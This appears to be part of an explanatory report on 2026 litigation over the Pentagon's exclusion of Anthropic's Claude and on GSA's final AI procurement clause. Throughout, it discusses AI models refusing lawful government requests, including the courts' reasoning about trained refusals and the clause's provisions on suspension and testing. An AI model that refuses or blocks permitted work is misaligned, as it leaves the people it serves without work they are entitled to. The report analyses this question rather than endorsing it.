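On this reasoning, a supplier can be a supply chain risk because it controls what its model will decline to do and might use that control in ways the Pentagon does not want, even if it plans no sabotage. A company that trains its current model to decline one kind of task could train the next version to decline another, and the Pentagon might find out only when an operation failed. The majority referred to the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly", as quoted in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*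 (2026).

The majority also gave Hegseth broad discretion. According to Clearinghouse, the judges saw weighing the risks of a new technology as part of his job and found that he had stayed within the limits set by the act and the Constitution.

The majority rejected both of Anthropic's constitutional claims. On due process, it held that the Pentagon had promptly told Anthropic that it was excluded and why, then given the company a fair chance to object. On free speech, it held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term that the department "deemed essential", not for supporting stricter regulation of AI.

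### Judge Henderson's dissent

Henderson disagreed with the majority about the act's definition of a supply chain risk. The Clearinghouse summary says she thought Anthropic "did fall" within it, but the word "not" is almost certainly missing, because otherwise she would have agreed with the majority on that point. Her view of section 4713 therefore seems close to Lin's view of section 3252, even though section 4713 is broader and does not require an adversary.

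### Where the two rulings conflict

Both rulings can stand because they concern different legal measures. The Pentagon may keep Claude out of its information technology, including work that contractors do for it. Those contractors may still use Claude for other customers, and civilian agencies may still buy it.

The courts' accounts of the facts are harder to reconcile. The majority relied on refusals that government users had experienced. Lin described only the one at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which did not involve Claude Gov, the version the Pentagon used. Claude Gov's monitoring software can score prompts for risk but cannot block them. The majority also relied on the dispute about a military operation, but Lin described only one executive's remark and noted that Michael had identified nothing Anthropic did to stop the use.

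Lin's findings weaken the majority's evidence but do not remove the underlying concern. Claude Gov also has some trained restrictions, and nobody can test a model on every request it might receive in a war.

A bigger problem for the majority is that the same reasoning would apply to most other AI suppliers. Leading developers generally train their models to refuse some requests. OpenAI went further and kept "full discretion" over filters that could block a lawful military task, yet the Pentagon signed a contract with it on the day Hegseth announced Anthropic's designation. The majority would probably answer that the Pentagon had an actual dispute with Anthropic and is entitled to decide whom to trust.

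CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, warned in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling increases uncertainty for contractors.

The built-in restrictions also had little to do with the contract term, because accepting "all lawful uses" would have removed two written bans without changing how Claude responds to any request. The Pentagon might still have learned something from Anthropic's refusal about how the company would train later models, which is probably the best link between the term and the risk.

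On free speech, the courts partly answered different questions. The majority considered whether the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for supporting AI regulation, while Lin considered whether the government had punished it for criticising the Pentagon's terms in public. The Pentagon could have resented Anthropic's interviews without caring about the company's views on regulation.

The majority thought that prompt notice after the decision satisfied due process, while Lin required notice beforehand because the government had shown no urgency. They were applying different statutes, but Lin's objection was based on the Constitution, which applies to both.

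### What the government may still do when a supplier refuses

The D.C. Circuit's majority treated Anthropic's refusal as a legitimate reason to exclude it, which suggests that the two judges saw nothing improper in the Pentagon's demand. But they did not rule that an "any lawful use" term is valid in every contract. For example, nobody asked them whether an agency could impose such a term on sellers of commercial products without violating the Federal Acquisition Streamlining Act. That question would have mattered more for GSA's March draft than for an agreement the Pentagon negotiated with one developer.

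An agency may drop a supplier for refusing a contract term, but not for complaining about it. Lin asked the government's lawyer whether the government could end a contract solely to stop public criticism of the President, and the lawyer would not say yes or no. Lin wrote that earlier cases had already settled that it could not, because criticism of the government is at the centre of what the First Amendment protects. When a supplier both refuses a term and complains about it, a court has to work out the agency's motive. Lin and the D.C. Circuit reached opposite conclusions about the Pentagon's motive.

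Exclusion beyond the Pentagon now depends on which statute an agency uses. Section 4713 is not limited to the Pentagon, so a civilian agency might try to use it against a supplier whose model refuses lawful requests. The agency would still have to find that the exclusion was necessary for national security and that no milder measure was reasonably available. That would be hard to show for a tool that summarises grant applications, but easier for one that helps protect a power grid.

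### Rehearing and appeals

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case en banc, meaning before the full court. The court does not appear to have ruled on the request by early December. The September ruling stands unless the full court rehears the case and reaches a different result, or the Supreme Court intervenes.

A week later, 17 former national security officials from both parties supported the request, including Avril Haines, a former director of national intelligence, and Susan Rice and Jake Sullivan, both former national security advisers. They argued that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors" because no other court can revisit it, according to *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision* (Vincent, 2026). That is true of section 4713, but other courts can still review designations under section 3252, as Lin did. The officials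 also argued that the Pentagon had never explained why it needed mass domestic surveillance or how it could carry it out lawfully.

In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticised how the majority interpreted the act. He wrote that the majority had relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, although Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat.

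In November, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear the case. He noted that since 2018 it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases. Three cases are a small sample, and full courts rarely rehear cases, but they are most likely to do so when a panel has divided on a new and important question.

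The government's appeal of Lin's March injunction is before the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court that covers California. Both sides had asked that court to wait for the D.C. Circuit's ruling. Any appeal from Lin's August judgment would also go to the Ninth Circuit, which does not have to follow the D.C. Circuit. If the Ninth Circuit agreed with Lin that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, two appeals courts would have reached opposite conclusions about the same dispute, and the Supreme Court would have more reason to hear it.

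## The clause issued in autumn 2026

GSA issued the final version of its AI clause at the end of September 2026, and it took effect on 19 October. The final version does not appear to restore the "any lawful use" term, which GSA had dropped in June. GSA also relaxed several duties that companies had called unworkable, but it gave agencies more freedom to stop using a supplier's system.

### Comments on the June draft

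At GSA's listening session on 14 July, speakers raised the definitions of data, the treatment of commercial licences, open-source models and the clause's scope, according to Alston & Bird. Contractors thought the new draft was better than the March one but still wanted changes, as Robles (2026) reported in *GSA’s draft AI procurement rule has improved but needs further reforms*.

Jessica Tillipman, the procurement law scholar, used the session to propose a test for which records of the government's AI use deserve protection. Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, describes its three questions: whether the information is tied to government use, whether it reveals how the government operates, and whether many records together could reveal this even if no single record does. For example, one log entry showing that an immigration office used a chatbot reveals little, but a month of entries might show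 which city the office planned to target next.

GSA received more than 75 written comments by the 3 August deadline. Palantir, Nvidia and Microsoft were particularly concerned about models that one company publishes and another supplies to the government, according to Will's *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (2026).

Nvidia argued that the June draft would shut open-weight models, which anyone can download, out of government contracts. The developer of such a model may not know that a contractor is using it and may never receive any government data, so it has no reason to accept a flow-down clause. Nvidia cited a July letter in which more than 230 companies, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, supported open-weight models. They argued that closed models are not inherently safe and that open ones help customers avoid depending on one supplier.

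Palantir, whose platform runs other companies' models, objected to the duties GSA had placed on contractors, calling it "irrational" to make a platform responsible for every aspect of how someone else's model behaves. It also asked GSA to withdraw the proposal, arguing that the agency had no independent authority to make a government-wide rule. Palantir was partly right to call the rule government-wide, because although the clause applies only to GSA's own contracts, agencies across the government place orders under them.

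The two companies' arguments are hard to accommodate together. If neither the developer nor the platform is responsible for an open model's behaviour, the agency bears the risk and has to test the model before relying on it.

Other commenters also focused on duties that contractors could not carry out. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement wrote that contractors generally cannot guarantee that another company's model is neutral or stop that company's staff from reviewing content. The Professional Services Council (PSC, 2026) welcomed the narrower licence but asked GSA to phase in the requirements. The Association for Competitive Technology (2026) wanted GSA to disclose its benchmarks for testing models. Some companies warned that they might look for government work outside GSA's contracts.

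EFF, CDT and two other civil society groups objected to the Unbiased AI Principles in a joint letter.

### A class deviation first

GSA issued the clause as a class deviation and left formal rulemaking for later. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that on 28 September GSA added the clause to the memorandum it had been using since January to overhaul the rest of the GSAR. Contracting officers could use the clause in new contracts immediately and had to use it from 19 October. They could also add it to existing contracts, although changing a standard commercial contract requires the contractor's agreement.

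The public commented on two drafts of the clause, but GSA made further changes after the second, so companies became subject to some wording they had not seen before. The deviation stays in force until GSA rescinds it or completes a formal rulemaking, which will include another comment period. GSA has not announced dates for the rulemaking, but companies can send feedback through its website in the meantime.

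GSA planned to add the clause to the MAS through Refresh 34 on 6 November, after a webinar on 26 October, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). It is unclear whether GSA issued the refresh on that date.

Companies with existing MAS contracts would then have to sign a mass modification. For an earlier refresh, the law firm Bradley (2026) expected a 60-day deadline, while GSA's general guidance allows 90 days. If GSA issued Refresh 34 on schedule, contractors would have until January or February 2027 to sign, depending on which period applied. Many existing MAS contracts may therefore still have lacked the clause in early December.

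### Permitted uses and refusals

| Subject | March draft | June draft | October clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | "For any lawful Government purpose" | "Strictly limited" to the contracted work | No sign that the March wording returned |
| Refusals | Banned if based on the supplier's "discretionary policies" | Ban apparently removed | No sign of the ban, but a duty on factual answers might affect some refusals |
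| Precedence | Overrides conflicting commercial terms | Same | Same, and expressly covers terms accepted online |
| Scope | "Artificial Intelligence capabilities", including AI that contractors use themselves | Language models that process government data, with exemptions | Products the government buys in which a language model is a material feature |
| Foreign AI | Bans foreign systems and components | Contractors must "maximize" use of American models | Keeps foreign-control requirements, with an exception for some open models and components |
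| Neutrality | "Commercial efforts" to follow the Unbiased AI Principles | Full compliance | "Reasonable efforts" on accuracy and objectivity |
| Suspension | For "performance issues" | Until the supplier fixes "performance issues" | "At any time" |

GSA apparently did not restore the "any lawful use" term, though the best evidence for this is how others described the clause. Will's report on its main changes mentions neither a licence for every lawful purpose nor a ban on refusals. EFF's legal director, Corynne McSherry, said in October that the government was "moving in the right direction", and her criticism concerned the wording on ideology. EFF had condemned the licence in April and would probably have objected if GSA had brought it back.

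This evidence does not show that GSA kept the June licence word for word. A change in wording could matter to a supplier with a strict usage policy, because the licence's scope determines which parts of that policy conflict with the clause.

The clause takes precedence over a contractor's conflicting policies and terms of service. According to Wiley's alert, these include "click-wrap" and "browse-wrap" agreements, which customers accept by clicking a button or just using a website. An agency employee who clicks "I agree" while setting up an account therefore cannot give away rights that the clause protects.

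One new sentence, which might affect refusals, requires contractors to make "reasonable efforts" to build, train and set up their models "to respond to user prompts" for facts or analysis. GSA seems to have adapted this from the truth-seeking principle in President Trump's July 2025 order. That principle concerns how accurately a model answers, and Will interprets the new sentence as a requirement to respond factually. But its literal wording also requires contractors to try to make their models respond, and it mentions training, which the March ban on refusals did not require.

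For example, an environmental agency might ask how a toxic chemical breaks down in a river, and the model might decline because its developer trained it to avoid the topic of chemical weapons. The agency could argue that the supplier had not made reasonable efforts to let the model answer a factual question. The supplier could reply that the caution was reasonable, or that the sentence concerns the quality of answers rather than whether the model must give one. The supplier's reading is more natural. The sentence also would not cover requests for actions, such as deleting records or tracking a phone.

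### Suspension, testing and notice

The October clause gives the government the right to suspend use of a model "at any time". In the June draft, a suspension would have lasted until the supplier dealt with "performance issues", so the agency would have needed to identify a problem. The agency can now stop using a model because the model refuses too many requests, a rival is better, or officials no longer trust the supplier.

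The right to stop gives an agency a simple response to refusals. The agency does not have to prove that the supplier broke a promise, but it cannot make the supplier change the model. This right may be enough for a civilian office that can buy a similar product elsewhere. It would help less if the agency had built its work around one model and had no replacement ready. The supplier still has no equivalent right to suspend service.

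The government also kept its broad right to run automated tests, including tests for bias, truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited ideological content". A benefits office, for instance, could submit several hundred ordinary case files that mention suicide or drug use and count how many the system refuses to summarise.

*AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) explains that agencies can test the system as the supplier has deployed and configured it for them. A test of the model alone could miss a filter that blocks many of the agency's requests. The contractor must make best efforts to provide the tools and interfaces needed for testing.

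GSA kept the seven-day deadline for reporting certain material changes. The October list of these changes includes weaker guardrails, more biased or less truthful answers, and worse performance. The notice must explain the change, its purpose, how the supplier evaluated it and any negative effects. As Zava points out, the seven days start when the contractor identifies the change, so the agency may learn of it only after the new version is in use.

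The rule is also lopsided because GSA listed weaker guardrails, but not stronger ones, among the changes a supplier must report. A supplier whose update made a model decline more requests from investigators would have to report it only if the change counted as worse performance or fell into another listed category. An agency would have to rely mostly on its own tests to detect new refusals.

It gets some time for those tests when a supplier replaces a model, because GSA kept the 30-day and 15-day overlap periods from the March draft.

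The October clause relaxes its requirements for contractors that do not control the model. If another company decides to retire the model, the contractor must pass on the notice within five business days and make best efforts to provide the replacement as soon as it becomes available. The agency's time for testing then depends on the developer. Anthropic, for example, told customers on 30 September that one of its Claude models would retire on 30 November, which gave them 61 days.

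The clause also requires records of what AI agents do. The contractor must provide a summary of the system's intermediate actions, the models it used, the sources it retrieved and any access by human reviewers, to the extent that the system performs and records these functions. If the system cannot provide these records when the contract begins, the contractor may use an interim method while it makes best efforts to develop the capability.

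These records might help an agency work out why an agent stopped before finishing a task. For example, they could show that the system passed a request to a different model, which then declined it. But if a refusal came from training, the records would not necessarily show its cause. GSA acknowledges in the clause that the summary is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning".

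### Neutrality

GSA removed the ban on encoding "partisan or ideological judgments" and most references to the Unbiased AI Principles. Contractors must instead use reasonable efforts to make their models put accuracy, objectivity and scientific inquiry first, and acknowledge uncertainty when reliable sources leave gaps or disagree.

Tillipman greeted the change with "Hallelujah" and said it reflected how unworkable the principles were, both technically and in contracts. She added that GSA could do only so much, because the President's order still requires agencies to buy models that follow the principles. Will reported that contractors must still provide related documentation and testing methods if the government asks.

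The right to test for "unsolicited ideological content" drew the most criticism. McSherry supported testing for bias but did not know what the phrase meant, and worried that officials could use it to reject suppliers whose models gave answers they disliked. Quinn Anex-Ries of CDT called the clause a significant improvement but said an administration with a political agenda could still interpret its wording on objectivity broadly.

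The word "unsolicited" narrows the test, because an official who asks for the best arguments for a carbon tax has requested the opinions in the answer. A model that declined a lawful request and then lectured the official about the ethics of policing would be easier to criticise. The supplier could address the ideological content by removing the lecture and keeping the refusal, but the agency would still not have the answer it needs.

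The power to suspend makes these vague terms more important. A supplier might persuade a court that its model was objective, but an agency can stop using the model without accusing the supplier of bias. A supplier that depends on government sales therefore has some reason to keep its model from giving answers that officials might dislike, even if it thinks it could win in court.

GSA also capped the contractor's liability for decommissioning after a termination for cause at 25 percent of the value of the affected order. The June draft had proposed a cap but left the percentage blank.

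### Which contracts and suppliers the clause covers

The clause applies when the government buys a chatbot, agent or other product in which a language model is a material feature, and the model receives or produces government data. It does not apply to tools that a contractor uses only internally, unless the contracting officer identifies them as covered.

That resolves much of the uncertainty for a consultancy that uses a chatbot to help write a report for an agency. The agency receives the report but has no access to the chatbot, so the clause would not normally apply. Under the June draft, the consultancy might have had to argue that its use of the chatbot was "incidental" to the work.

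Wiley's alert describes the clause as "self-deleting", meaning that it has no effect if its conditions are not met. An officer can therefore include it in a contract without first working out whether a language model is involved. The contractor then has to decide whether the clause applies to its product, and defend that decision if the agency disagrees.

GSA widened the scope in one respect by expressly covering document and productivity tools that use a language model. Its June proposal would have exempted models embedded in common commercial products, such as word processors. The clause would probably apply if an agency buys a word processor partly for its AI writing assistant and uses the assistant on government documents, but not if the agency does not need the assistant and nobody uses it.

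#### Subcontractors

GSA's June draft sorted AI companies into four roles, each with its own duties. The October clause drops those roles and bases duties mainly on whether a company handles government data. Bruce Andrews of Nvidia had asked for this in his comment on the draft, writing, "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship."

The contractor must pass the clause on to subcontractors that design, develop, deploy, operate or monitor a language model that processes government data as part of the product. GSA defines a subcontractor as a company that processes, transmits or handles such data. A developer that runs its model in its own cloud would normally qualify because it receives the government's prompts, but a developer that only publishes its model's weights would not.

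The contractor remains responsible for carrying out the clause and must now use best efforts to vet its subcontractors. GSA kept the June draft's 72-hour deadline for reporting violations and the option to rely on attestations. A contractor still cannot force a large developer to sign. The firm that sells VA a document-analysis tool would still need its developer to accept the clause if the developer's servers processed VA's files, but it could avoid that negotiation by running a suitable open-weight model itself.

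#### Three kinds of open model

GSA distinguishes between models according to how much their developers publish:

- A fully open model has its architecture, weights, code and datasets available for public inspection.
- An open-weight model has public weights, but its training code and data are not public.
- An open-LLM component is open-source software that anyone may use, study, change and share.

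Contractors do not have to pass down requirements on foreign origin, ownership or control to fully open models or open-source components. This exception does not cover open-weight models. GSA may have reasoned that outsiders can examine how a developer trained a fully open model, while weights alone reveal much less about hidden flaws.

The exception helps with BSA's complaint that nobody can trace the origin of every piece of open-source software. It does less for the companies that signed the July letter defending open-weight models, because most of the best-known open-weight models come without their full training data. A contractor can use such a model without asking its developer to accept duties concerning data the developer never receives, but the contractor may still have to investigate who developed the model and whether a foreign government controls that company.

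An agency can also get around an open-weight model's refusals by having the model retrained, if its licence allows. GSA's treatment of these models therefore affects how much an agency depends on a developer's decisions, even when a contract has no "any lawful use" term.

#### Records of government use

GSA adopted a definition of "government usage context" much like the one Tillipman had proposed in July. The term means records that exist because the government used the model and that either reveal how the government works or support a material inference about its nonpublic activities. A set of records can qualify even if each one reveals little on its own.

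The definition protects agencies from a supplier that might learn about an investigation or a policy change by studying their traffic. It may also make usage policies harder to enforce. For example, a supplier might suspect mass surveillance because an agency submits millions of location records every night, but that pattern is information about how the agency works. If the clause restricts the supplier's use of such information, as the definition suggests, the supplier could find it hard to investigate without breaking the contract.

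GSA widened access for companies that provide services such as hosting, technical support, security and maintenance. These companies may see government data "only to the extent necessary" to perform the contract. A supplier could argue that checking for misuse is part of security, but an agency might answer that the exception covers attacks on the system, not lawful uses that the supplier dislikes.

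When a contract ends, the supplier must permanently delete government data and anything it custom-built for the government, unless the agency directs otherwise in writing. Zava notes that this includes the weights of any model the supplier has fine-tuned, or trained further, for the agency. An agency that had paid to make a model refuse fewer of its requests would therefore need to arrange to keep that version if it wanted to continue using it.

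The Alliance for Digital Innovation, a technology trade group, saw "many improvements" in the final clause but said parts of it could still discourage companies from selling to the government. Palantir and Nvidia did not respond to Will's requests for comment, and Microsoft declined.

### Anthropic's return to GSA's programmes

Anthropic was again selling to civilian agencies through GSA by the time the clause took effect. On 27 October, GSA announced an expanded OneGov agreement that gives agencies a 40 percent discount on Claude (Wilkinson, 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*).

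GSA had dropped Anthropic from the MAS and ended its $1 OneGov agreement in February, then restored the company's access after Judge Rita Lin's injunction in March.

The $1 offer was also available again by the autumn, and Anthropic extended it to the end of October. GSA does not appear to have said publicly when it revived the offer or whether it attached new conditions. The court's injunction is the most likely reason Anthropic could return, but it did not require GSA to negotiate a larger discount, which GSA was evidently willing to do by October.

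The new agreement charges agencies by the token, a small piece of text that a model reads or writes, and sets no minimum purchase. OpenAI had moved to similar pricing in its new OneGov agreement in September. Agencies pay only for what they use, but their bills are harder to predict, and a few heavy users can account for much of the cost.

The pricing also makes it easier for an agency to leave. If Claude declined too many of its requests, the agency could send the work to another supplier and stop paying Anthropic for it. An agency that had paid in advance for a large number of users would have less reason to switch.

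Neither GSA nor Anthropic appears to have published terms on how agencies may use Claude under the agreement. It is therefore unclear whether Anthropic kept its bans on mass domestic surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare for these customers, or whether the agreement includes the October clause. The surveillance ban matters more here because the buyers include law enforcement agencies but few agencies that would have a use for autonomous weapons.

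GSA announced the agreement about a month after the D.C. Circuit upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude, which did not apply to civilian agencies.
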